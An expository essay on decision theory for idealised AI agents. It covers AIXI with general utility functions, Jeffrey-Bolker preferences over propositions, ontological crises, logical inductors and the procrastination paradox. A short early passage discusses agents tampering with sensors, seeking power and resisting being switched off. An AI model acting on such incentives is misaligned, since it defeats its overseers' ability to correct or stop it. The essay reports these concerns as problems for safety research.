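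Wyeth and Hutter planned to study utility functions that are further from computable. Wyeth's June 2026 post *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* links to a paper on classifying functions of real numbers by how uncomputable they are. That classification could help with such a study, but no theory of agents with these utilities seems to have followed. Wyeth's August 2026 post presents an algorithm for averaging only over computable hypotheses that never stop predicting, which is more relevant to the missing probability than to the utility function.

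### What the designer still has to write

An ideal agent does not need a reward, because Wyeth and Hutter's agent is well defined and has an optimal policy even when its observations include no reward. The mathematics works for any continuous utility function, whether it values clean floors, dirty floors or a particular pattern of static on a television.

A designer who wants clean floors still has to write the utility function. A utility function on histories can penalise tricks such as taping over the sensor, but Mennen pointed out that the list of forbidden tricks would have to be perfect, because a powerful agent would exploit any flaw in it. A utility function on the state of the world needs no such list, but it has to describe a clean floor in terms the agent can match to whatever model it learns.

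Replacing the reward with a utility function also does not remove the incentive to seek power. Wyeth and Hutter studied general utility functions partly because AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. But an agent whose utility rises with every day of clean floors has much the same reason to stop people from switching it off. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth hopes to find some constraints on reasonable utility functions but does not expect writing one that is both safe and useful to be easy.

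## Utility assigned to propositions instead of complete worlds

A designer who writes a utility function on worlds has to describe a clean floor in terms of whatever the world turns out to consist of. Abram Demski thinks this difficulty comes from assigning utility to worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he proposes that a rational agent evaluates propositions, such as "the floor is clean", and need not derive these evaluations from a utility function on worlds. He calls this view subjective utility. It comes largely from Richard Jeffrey's theory of preference among propositions in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

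### Reductive utility

Reductive utility, the view that Demski opposes, combines three tenets: a rational agent's beliefs are about physically complete worlds, a utility function on these worlds represents its preferences, and this function is computable. The third tenet excludes the button example, but someone could hold the first two without the third. The first tenet assumes that the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and that a list of elementary statements about this stuff settles every question. No statement on the list follows from the others. Demski lets the view include a few extra facts, such as the agent's location in the universe.

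If utility is a function of complete physical worlds, it can depend only on physical facts. If an agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function must therefore contain a procedure for detecting them in an arrangement of particles. An agent that knew every physical fact could be unsure about value only if it was unsure about the calculation. On this view, someone who knows exactly what happens in a lobster's nerves as it boils, and has nothing left to calculate, cannot still wonder how bad it is.

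Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. People have beliefs about tables, promises and other people, but most people in history had none about quarks. This approach treats tables and quarks alike, because an agent infers both from its experience. Agents also never finish describing a possibility. Someone who imagines a clean floor can add that it is raining outside, then that the neighbour is at home, and so on, without ever reaching a complete world.

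Advances in physics cause further trouble. Suppose a cleaning robot has a utility function on configurations of particles, and then learns that the universe consists of fields. The function no longer applies to anything the robot believes exists, so somebody has to redefine it even though the owner still wants the same thing.

These are good reasons not to build an agent around a list of worlds, but a utility function on worlds might still fit its preferences. Demski later said that the essay sets up a false dichotomy for illustration, and he separated three points in it: beliefs can attach directly to propositions, utility can too, and an uncomputable utility function seems less strange if the agent never has to evaluate worlds.

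### The value of a proposition

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions such as "It rains", "I take an umbrella" and "I take an umbrella and it rains". A proposition's desirability is how good the agent would consider the news that it is true. Savage's theory assigns probabilities to events and utilities to consequences, and uses acts to connect the two.

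News can be good or bad because of what else it suggests. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who likes large flats and learns that they will rent one of 200 square metres. They may not be pleased, because a flat that size is probably expensive and in a bad location.

Even things that look like final outcomes have values that depend on probabilities. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp and then might drown. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think cramp and drowning are.

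We can work out the value of "A or B" from the values of A and B if they are incompatible. An agent that learns only that one of them is true gives A a probability of P(A)/[P(A) + P(B)], and B the rest. The value of the news is the average of the two values, weighted by these probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose A has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 10, and B has a probability of 0.3 and a value of −5. After learning "A or B", the agent assigns probability 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, so "A or B" has a value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1.

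The same rule gives the value of A from any list of incompatible ways in which A could be true. We get the same value for the swim whether we divide it by whether the swimmer gets cramp or by the temperature of the water. The value of each part is also an average, so the agent can stop dividing whenever it has a good enough estimate.

### The axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for this formula to describe them. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B belong to it, so do "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". Bolker adds two assumptions about this algebra:

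- It is complete: any set of incompatible propositions has a disjunction in the algebra, even if the set is infinite.
- It is atomless: every proposition except the contradiction follows from a more specific one that is not a contradiction either.

We can usually make a proposition more specific by adding how some coin would land. A world would be a proposition that can't be made more specific, so an atomless algebra contains no worlds. Demski notes that Jeffrey does not seem philosophically committed to the assumption that the algebra is atomless.

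The agent ranks every proposition except the contradiction. If A ≻ B means that it prefers A, and A ∼ B that it is indifferent, the axioms are:

- Ordering: for any A and B, either A ≻ B, B ≻ A or A ∼ B, and the ranking is transitive.
- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If they are incompatible and A ∼ B, then A ∼ (A or B) ∼ B.
- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, A ∼ B, the agent is not indifferent between A and C, and (A or C) ∼ (B or C). Then (A or D) ∼ (B or D) for every D that is incompatible with A and B.
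- Continuity: suppose each proposition in the sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … implies the next, and A is the disjunction of them all. If B ≻ A ≻ C, then from some point on B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C. The same holds for sequences that narrow towards A.

Averaging means that the news that A or B has happened is never better than news of the better one or worse than news of the worse one. It resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but is much weaker, because independence covers mixtures of A and B in any proportion, while averaging combines them only with the probabilities the agent already gives them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that averaging does not directly conflict with the choices in the Allais paradox.

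The impartiality axiom is about a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B both have a value of 0, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and C has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 10. Then "A or C" has a value of 5 and "B or C" has a value of 2.5. The agent prefers "A or C" because A is less probable than B, so its value of 0 counts for less. If A and B were equally probable, "A or C" and "B or C" would have the same value. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use in place of C.

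It is hard to see why anyone would accept this axiom without already accepting the averaging formula. Jeffrey admitted this, writing "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome replies that Savage's axiom about prizes, which is also used to test whether two events are equally probable, has the same weakness.

### The theorem and what it leaves open

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presented the resulting theorem to philosophers. If the algebra is complete and atomless and the preferences satisfy the four axioms, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that

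A ranks at least as high as B exactly when v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B)

A signed measure v is additive over incompatible propositions, as probability is, but can take negative values. The desirability V(A) is the ratio v(A)/P(A). Since v and P are both additive, V(A or B) equals [v(A) + v(B)]/[P(A) + P(B)] when A and B are incompatible, which is the averaging formula again.

Bolker explains the role of impartiality in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. The desirability of A is the number x at which the measure x × P(A) − v(A) equals zero. Averaging and continuity guarantee a family of measures, one for each x, whose zeros give the agent's ranking. Impartiality holds exactly when all of these measures can be built from a single pair, P and v.

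The axioms also require the agent to give every proposition except the contradiction a probability above zero. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be worth exactly as much as A, but the averaging axiom puts its value strictly between those of A and B unless the agent is indifferent between them. Bolker therefore leaves propositions with probability zero out of the algebra.

The theorem does not determine P and V uniquely. Any other pair of measures with the same ranking has the form

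P′ = cv + dP and v′ = av + bP, so that V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

where ad − bc is positive, P′ is positive for every proposition in the ranking, and P′ gives a probability of 1 to the proposition that is true in any case. If we give that proposition a value of 0 on both scales, the formulas become

P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + cV(A)] and V′(A) = aV(A)/[1 + cV(A)]

Let us return to A and B from the first example and let C be "neither A nor B", with a probability of 0.5 and a value of −1. The average of all three is then 0. Suppose that further detail about A, B or C makes no difference to its value. With a = 1 and c = 0.1, the two descriptions of the agent are:

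| Proposition | First probability | First value | Second probability | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 10 | 0.40 | 5 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.50 | −1 | 0.45 | −1.11 |
| B | 0.30 | −5 | 0.15 | −10 |

The agent ranks the propositions in the same order under both descriptions, so its preferences don't determine which description is right. B is more probable than A under the first description and much less probable under the second. The second description doubles A's probability and halves its value, so the product of the two stays the same.

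In Savage's theory, we could find out whether an agent thinks A or B is more probable by asking whether it would rather win a prize if A is true or if B is true. Jeffrey's agent does not have to rank such bets, and some of them are impossible. For example, nobody can arrange for tomorrow to be sunny if a coin lands heads. Broome reports that Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that the agent can keep its actual beliefs about what causes what.

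If values have no upper or lower bound, 1 + cV(A) can stay positive for every A only if c is 0, which makes the probabilities unique. Savage's theory rules out unbounded utilities because an agent could combine them into a gamble with an infinite value. Jeffrey's theory allows them because an agent cannot choose the probabilities needed to build such a gamble. The St. Petersburg game still does not fit Bolker's axioms, because v has to be finite and a prize of 2ⁿ with a probability of 1/2ⁿ adds 1 to v for every n.

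Many economists want to infer a person's beliefs from their preferences, and the encyclopedia suggests that this is one reason they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce (1999) says he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, because doing so requires unduly strong assumptions about preference. Anyone who wants unique probabilities can add axioms about which propositions the agent considers more likely. The lack of unique probabilities doesn't harm Demski's proposal, which concerns how an agent should evaluate things, not how an observer could discover its beliefs.

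### From worlds to propositions and back

An agent with probabilities and a utility function U on worlds can define the desirability V(A) of a proposition A as the expected value of U given A. Suppose the floor is clean each day with probability 1/2, independently of other days, and a clean floor on day t adds 1/2ᵗ to utility. The proposition that the floor is clean on day 1 then has a desirability of 0.75, which is 0.5 for that day plus an expected 0.25 for all later days.

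To match Bolker's axioms, we also have to treat two propositions as the same if they differ only in worlds whose total probability is zero. In this example, every complete record of clean and dirty days has probability zero, so no single record remains in the ranking.

Recovering worlds from propositions is harder. An atomless algebra has no most specific consistent propositions to serve as worlds. One suggestion is to complete the algebra by adding every missing disjunction, but the result is still atomless. Every consistent proposition in the completion follows from a consistent proposition in the original algebra, which can always be made more specific. Bolker's algebra is already complete, so this procedure would add nothing to it.

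Ultrafilters provide worlds even in an atomless algebra. An ultrafilter is a consistent set of propositions that contains either A or "not A" for every A, along with everything that follows from its members. It therefore settles every question, as a world does, although no single consistent proposition in an atomless algebra entails all of its members. The mathematician Marshall Stone proved that any Boolean algebra corresponds to an algebra of sets of its ultrafilters, so the decision theorist Peter Fishburn sees no real harm in imagining Bolker's propositions as sets. But the general proof that ultrafilters exist does not construct them, and usually nobody can write one down.

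We can often recover a utility for each world by looking at more and more specific propositions. In the example above, "the floor is clean on each of the first n days" has utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches 1, the utility of a floor that is always clean, as n grows. Bolker describes utility as the derivative of v with respect to P, or roughly the amount of v per unit of probability near a given world. The recovered function does not have to be computable.

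It is also arbitrary on any set of worlds with total probability zero. Suppose an agent is certain that it will press the button some day. "No press in the first n days" is then worth 10 for every n, because the agent still expects to press later, and the −10 for never pressing has no effect on its desirabilities. A designer might want to keep the −10 in case the agent's certainty is mistaken, although Demski could reply that nothing is missing, since the agent does not regard never pressing as a possibility.

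### Infinite disjunctions

Demski has suggested that Jeffrey's theory also drops countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite disjunction of incompatible propositions equals the sum of their probabilities. A real agent cannot enforce this rule by adjusting finitely many of its beliefs, so a theory without it would be more realistic.

In Bolker's version, however, completeness and continuity restore the rule. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to pressing the button some day and 0.1 to never pressing it, but its probabilities for a first press on each day add up to only 0.6, including 0.1 for day 1. Let S be "never pressed, or first pressed on day 1". The value of S is 0, because its two parts are equally probable and worth −10 and 10.

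As n grows, the proposition "S, or first pressed after day n" narrows towards S, so by continuity its value should approach 0. But a press after day n always has a probability of at least 0.3 and a value of 10, so the disjunction is worth at least (0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 6. The agent therefore violates continuity. It can satisfy the axiom only if its probabilities for the separate days add up to 0.9.

Demski's claim does hold for weaker versions of the theory. The averaging formula concerns two propositions at a time, and we can adopt it as an axiom without Bolker's continuity. Zoltan Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) covers representations in which probabilities only have to add up over finitely many propositions. But an agent with such probabilities can be like the one above, which is 90% sure it will press some day although its probabilities for the individual days add up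 to only 60%. The missing 30% belongs to ultrafilters that contain "pressed some day" as well as "not on day 1", "not on day 2" and so on for every day, a combination that no ordinary history satisfies.

### Deliberation and changes of mind

One critic of Demski's essay says that the theory describes deliberation poorly, because people deciding what to do imagine what might follow, judge how likely and how good each result is, and combine the two judgements. Another reader reported the opposite experience when choosing between a video game, some work and the piano. Imagining a dull game already felt different from imagining an absorbing one, with no separate step of evaluation.

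Introspection probably can't settle this. Jeffrey's formula also weights the value of each possibility by its probability, so it fits the critic's description quite well, but it doesn't require the process to end in complete outcomes. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

A more serious complaint is that the theory assumes fixed probabilities. The agent compares A with B by the utility it would expect on learning each, given its current probabilities. But people also change their probabilities by thinking, without new evidence, as when someone finds a mistake in a proof. Bolker's theorem derives the probabilities from preferences instead of assuming them, but this only partly answers the complaint, because the theorem describes the agent's preferences at one time. Savage's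 theory has no rule for such changes either, so they are no reason to return to assigning utility to complete worlds. Demski hopes to fill the gap with logical inductors, algorithms that keep revising their probabilities for mathematical statements.

### Good news and good decisions

Jeffrey's theory has often led to evidential decision theory, the rule that an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Broome illustrates the problem with this rule using a game between twins who think alike but care only about themselves. Each twin gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nicely, that twin gets 0 and the nasty one gets 7.

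Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do. The news that you act nicely is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and the news that you act nastily is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends acting nicely. Causal decision theory recommends acting nastily, because you cannot influence your twin and you get more by acting nastily whatever your twin does.

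Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory is sound as a theory of value even if it fails as a theory of decision. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely, because your twin would probably act nicely too. An agent can use the theory to judge how good things are and another rule to choose.

Joyce makes this division precise with a theorem that can support both rules. It describes an agent's beliefs and preferences under a supposition:

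value of an act = Σ P(result, supposing the act) × value of the act with that result

An evidential theorist reads "supposing the act" as learning that you perform it, which gives the figures above. A causal theorist reads it as bringing the act about, which doesn't change the probability q that your twin is nice. Acting nicely is then worth 5q, and acting nastily is worth 7q + (1 − q) = 6q + 1, which is always more. On Joyce's account, the two theorists agree about value and disagree only about the standpoint from which to judge an act. Joyce's theorem requires more information than Bolker's, because the agent must also have comparative beliefs under suppositions.

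This seems a good defence against the charge that Jeffrey's theory commits us to evidential decision theory. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum essay in favour of the theory, similarly distinguishes a framework for describing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing. The framework is still odd in that the agent assigns probabilities to its own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cite Isaac Levi's objection that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, and replies by Joyce and Włodek Rabinowicz that they are meaningful and often needed in deliberation.

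When the agent becomes certain of what it will do, its other options have a probability of zero and drop out of the ranking, so it can no longer rank its second choice above its third. Joyce addresses this by using conditional probabilities that remain defined even when the condition has a probability of zero.

### Are Savage's small worlds enough?

A defender of Savage can say that his theory doesn't require anyone to evaluate the whole universe. He applied it to "small worlds", limited scenarios that leave out most of reality. For example, someone making an omelette who wonders whether the next egg is rotten can list the few possible results and decide.

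Demski replies that an agent also needs to extend a small world when it leaves out something important, and to keep its judgements in different small worlds consistent. Suppose the cook remembers that a guest may be allergic to eggs. In Jeffrey's theory, the cook divides "I serve an omelette" into cases with and without an allergic guest, and the averaging formula connects the values of these cases to the value of the original proposition. A version of Savage's theory that did the same for every small world would look much like Jeffrey's. Joyce also lists small-world decisions among the main problems with Savage's theorem.

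Savage's theory has another problem even within a single small world, because the agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between cocoa and lemonade. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome must specify the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theory then includes an act that produces this outcome in cold weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that no agent should have to rank something it considers impossible.

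Later work has reduced this problem. According to the encyclopedia's notes, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the same result needs only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state. Savage's approach therefore seems good enough for an isolated decision, but Jeffrey's has the advantage for an agent that must make many decisions and keeps noticing new considerations.

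### When the agent's ontology changes

An ontology is the set of objects and properties an agent uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies agents whose utility function refers to the states of one model and who then adopt a better model. Such an agent has no goal it can plan for until it translates its utility function into the terms of the new model.

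De Blanc suggests finding the correspondence between the two models' states that makes the models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state then gets the weighted average utility of the old states it corresponds to. Suppose a robot's old model has only clean floors, with a utility of 1, and dirty floors, with a utility of 0. The new model includes floors with a thin film of grease. If such a floor corresponds to "clean" with a weight of 0.7 and to "dirty" with a weight of 0.3, its utility is 0.7.

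This gives the robot a goal again, but possibly the wrong one, because states that behave alike can differ in ways people care about. For example, a floor with an invisible toxic residue might behave almost exactly like a clean one in every respect the old model describes.

An agent with Jeffrey's preferences can handle small changes more easily. When it learns about grease, it can keep the proposition "the floor is clean" and its value, and add propositions about grease to the algebra. But it still needs to know how likely it is that a floor with a given amount of grease counts as clean, so its beliefs must contain the information that de Blanc puts into the correspondence. Larger changes can remove a proposition. If someone mainly wants to please the gods and comes to believe that there are none, "the gods are pleased" drops out of their ranking, and Jeffrey's theory provides no rule for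 replacing it.

Vanessa Kosoy accepts that ontology is a real problem for reductive utility but thinks that Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would include a language for the propositions, a rule for how the agent revises their desirabilities after an observation, and a proof that an agent built this way behaves well. Kosoy also denies that we have to give up utility functions. An agent could have a utility function over large-scale things, such as people and floors, and treat microscopic physics as a more detailed theory of how these things change. New physics would then change the agent's predictions but not what its utility is about.

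As an example, Kosoy cites infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that are part of the physical world. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected utility across that set. In this theory, utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what results they produce. The same computation can occur in a universe of particles or a universe of fields, so the same utility function can still apply if the physics changes.

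Kosoy acknowledges that the theory has caveats, chiefly its monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never regard running an additional computation as a loss. If people's experiences are computations, such an agent could not consider a life of torment worse than no life at all. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the agent to share ordinary human values. But the theory supports Kosoy's narrower point that a utility function can still apply after a change in ontology.

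One of Demski's two doubts about the large-scale approach was that an agent that assumes the worst about microscopic details might be afraid of every unusual experiment, in case it destroyed the world. Kosoy replied that the agent is not completely ignorant of these details, because its hypotheses specify them to different degrees and it can learn which hypotheses are right.

The other doubt is that people may have no fixed large-scale ontology. Demski imagines trying to reconcile the values of classical economics, in which individuals seek their own pleasure and markets set the rate of exchange between them, with those of a hippie who cares about good energy and being on the same wavelength. We cannot simply weight the two pictures and add them up, because they are largely about different things. Somebody has to work out how they fit together, and this philosophical work might never finish.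 If so, there may never be a final list of entities on which to define a utility function.

Kosoy considers this a question about people, not ideal agents. People are only partly coherent, so an AI system should learn how their preferences change, and we should not expect a theory of rationality to predict the changes. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem, but it concedes much of what Demski wants. A system that serves people whose concepts keep changing would have to follow the changes, and a utility function written in today's concepts would not specify how.

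## Acting on expectations when the utility function cannot be computed

An agent that values propositions has to revise those values as time passes. In the button example (utility 10 if a button is pressed on any day, −10 if it never is), the agent can do this with simple arithmetic, even though no program can compute the utility of a complete history.

### Revising the value day by day

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives the agent a probability of 1/2 for never pressing and ½ × 1/2ⁿ for first pressing on day n. After n days without a press, the agent rules out a first press on any of those days. The remaining chances of pressing add up to ½ × 1/2ⁿ, against ½ for never pressing, so

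P(ever pressing) = (½ × 1/2ⁿ) / (½ × 1/2ⁿ + ½) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1)

expected utility = 20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

On day 1, the news that the agent presses is worth 10 and the news that it does not is worth −3.33, so it presses. These have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and their weighted average is 0, the value the agent started with. The agent never has to examine an infinite sequence of days, because it only uses propositions such as "I press today" and "I never press".

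Demski points out that an agent with ordinary probabilities over worlds could do the same calculation. The example works because the probabilities for the separate days have a simple sum, not because the agent does without worlds.

The agent also predicts its own behavior rather poorly, since it assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing and then presses on the first day. But its doubt is useful, because an agent certain that it would press some day would have no reason to press today, while any doubt makes pressing today better.

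### A random program presses the button

In her review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy keeps the utility function and changes the probabilities. Suppose we choose a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, in a language where every program marks its own end. A program of k bits then has probability 1/2ᵏ. A machine runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps.

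We can calculate the exact chance of a press in the first n days. A program reads at most n bits in n steps, so we only have to try finitely many strings of coin flips. But the chance that the machine ever presses is the chance that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute.

To see why, suppose we knew the first 20 binary digits of Ω. We could run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that halt, until the total reached the number those digits give. Any program of 20 bits or fewer that was still running would then run forever, because if it halted it would add at least 1/2²⁰ and push the total above Ω. So we would know which of these programs halt. If we could compute as many digits as we liked, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

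The expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which no program can compute either. This problem never arises for a computable utility function on sequences of 0s and 1s if the probabilities of finite stretches are computable. A program needs only a fixed number of symbols to calculate the utility to a given accuracy, so a finite sum gives the expected value to that accuracy. With the button, whether the agent can calculate its expectations depends on its beliefs. Kosoy asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expectations an agent needs are computable, and nobody has given a general answer.

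The agent can still approximate Ω from below. If programs with a total probability of 0.3 have halted so far, Ω is at least 0.3 and the expected utility is at least −4, so the agent can prefer the machine's gamble to a certain −5. To choose between the gamble and a certain 0, the agent has to know whether Ω is above one half. Running the programs for long enough will confirm this if it is true, but if it is false, the agent may go on running them forever. It can get an upper limit on Ω only by proving that particular programs never halt.

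A crude upper limit on Ω is enough to make the original choice. If the agent knows one 10-bit program that loops forever, then Ω is at most 1023/1024, and leaving the button to the machine is worth at most 9.98. An agent that can get 10 by pressing the button itself should do so. Kosoy's example is harder for an agent that has to compare the gamble with many other options.

Demski answers difficulties of this kind by dropping countable additivity. The agent could then assign probability 1023/1024 to the machine pressing on some day and keep the correct probability for each day, even though the daily probabilities add up to only Ω. Every finite set of these beliefs is consistent, and the agent can compute all of them. But if Ω is 0.3, the agent values the gamble at 9.98 when it is worth −4. Dropping countable additivity therefore makes the expectations computable without making them accurate,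 and the agent still needs a standard for which probabilities are reasonable.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Demski takes that standard from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

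Their standard is based on a stock market:

1. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems, adding finitely many each day.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so we can read the price as a probability.
3. Traders are programs that produce a trading rule each day. The rule gives the number of shares to buy or sell at any prices, and a small change in prices may make only a small change in the trade. The time a trader takes to write its rule for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.
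4. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that simple logic has not yet ruled out, given the theorems so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without any upper limit.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices against which no efficient trading strategy with a finite tolerance for risk earns unlimited profits (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

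Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, each new share brings a guaranteed profit of 0.5, so the trader's profits grow without limit and these prices fail the test. A trader can also profit when it isn't known which of two statements is true. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 0.2 and ten in B at 0.3, for a total of 5. When the prover publishes "A or B", the shares are together worth at least 10, even if nobody ever proves A or B separately.

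Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce such prices. The program combines more and more traders, each with a budget, into one large trader. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ, so the large trader's total gain always stays below 1.

Suitable prices exist because the trading rules are continuous. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. If traders could buy at any price below 0.5 and sell at any other price, no price would balance the market. With a continuous rule, a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between. For a sequence of such statements, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 0.5.

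Several useful properties follow from this one condition. The price of every statement eventually settles, and the final prices are consistent probabilities. A logical inductor also learns patterns well before the prover can confirm them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to give a high probability, by day n, to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if running it would take far longer than n days. If nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, the inductor learns to give each of the ten possible values of such a digit a probability of about 10%.

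These guarantees all concern the long run. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor. The algorithm is also extremely slow, and no program can compute how long it will take to get close to its final prices. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical model, not a practical tool.

### The expected value of a formula

A logical inductor can also estimate numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues define a "logically uncertain variable" as a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, even if nobody knows which. An example is "1 if there are infinitely many twin primes, and 0 otherwise". For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

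Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)]

where Pₙ is the price on day n. Suppose the prices on day 4 are 0.9 for X > 0, 0.6 for X > ¼, 0.4 for X > ½ and 0.1 for X > ¾. The expected value is then 2.0/4 = 0.5. The estimate gets finer each day because the number of thresholds grows.

In the button example, let X be 1 if somebody ever presses the button and 0 if nobody does, so that utility is 20X − 10. Every statement in the sum is then equivalent to "somebody presses the button some day". As the inductor learns this equivalence, its expected value of X approaches the price of that statement. If the price is 0.7, the expected utility is 4. The formula for X can be written in one sentence, and the inductor never has to evaluate it on a complete history.

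Whether somebody presses the button is a mathematical question if the agent and its surroundings are programs with fixed code. If the button is physical, the agent also needs to assign probabilities to statements about what it observes. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the basic statements could describe the pixels of a webcam image, but they leave this to later work.

### Expectations in place of a utility function

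Demski proposes that an agent needs only expectations of this kind, which it may revise in any way as long as nobody can easily exploit them. A variable such as 20X − 10 replaces the utility function, and the condition on traders replaces the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms as the test of coherence.

In a discussion of the essay, Demski sketched a market in which traders would buy and sell shares in utility itself. Any rewards the agent receives would be partial payments on these shares. Even if the shares never paid anything, they would have a price, as collectors' items do, and traders would force that price to be consistent with other prices. Traders could also bet on how much utility there will be if the agent pulls a lever. These bets count only if the agent does pull it, so in the basic version the market gets feedback only about actions the agent takes.

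The essay's heading for this proposal, "Utility Is Not a Function", goes a little too far. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, in the long run, the expected value of a logically uncertain variable is its average over all consistent assignments of truth values, weighted by the final prices. Each assignment settles every statement, so it serves as a world in which the variable has a value. A function on worlds therefore still exists, but the agent doesn't have to compute it. Demski made this more modest claim when separating the points in the essay.

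The proposal also answers the complaint that Jeffrey's theory leaves no room for changing one's mind by thinking, since a logical inductor does this at every time step. Demski's August 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* defends Jeffrey's more general view that a rational agent may change its probabilities without becoming certain of any new fact.

### The procrastination paradox

The button comes from an older problem about trust, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up as the procrastination paradox. A series of agents, one for each day, all want somebody to press the button. Each presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will. Suppose they all trust proofs made by their successors. Today's agent then reasons as follows:

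1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
2. If it presses, somebody has pressed.
3. If it finds a proof, the proof is right, so somebody will press.
4. Somebody will therefore press after today, and I can leave the button alone.

Every agent reasons this way, so nobody presses, and each has "proved" something false. The error is in the third step. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true.

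Logical inductors have a weaker form of trust that avoids this contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, roughly, that

P(A now, given that the later probability of A will be above p) ≥ p

with an error that vanishes over time. If an inductor will later be more than 95% sure of A, then learning this now makes it at least about 95% sure. The exact theorem uses a gradual cut-off at p, so the inductor can still distrust its later opinion of a statement that refers to that very opinion.

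This removes the contradiction, but agents with such beliefs can still leave the button alone forever. Demski admits this for cases in which waiting has a real benefit. Suppose the effort of pressing lowers an agent's utility by 1, so that it gets 9 if it presses. If it leaves the button alone and believes that somebody will press later with probability p, it expects 20p − 10, which is more than 9 whenever p is above 0.95. An agent with a p of 0.98 expects 9.6 from waiting, so it doesn't press. If all its successors have the same p, nobody ever presses.

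If nobody ever presses, a logical inductor learns to give a probability near 0 to a press within the next million days, or within any other period that a program can calculate from the date. But it need not give a low probability to the claim that someone eventually presses. If the theorem prover could show that nobody ever presses, that probability would fall towards 0 and the agents would start pressing. So if they never press, no such proof exists. The final price of a statement that the prover can neither prove nor refute must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the condition on traders does not require it to be below 0.95.

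Demski compares this belief to a belief in non-standard numbers, which are larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number but do not contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic. In the same way, the agents can coherently expect a press, but not on any day that will arrive.

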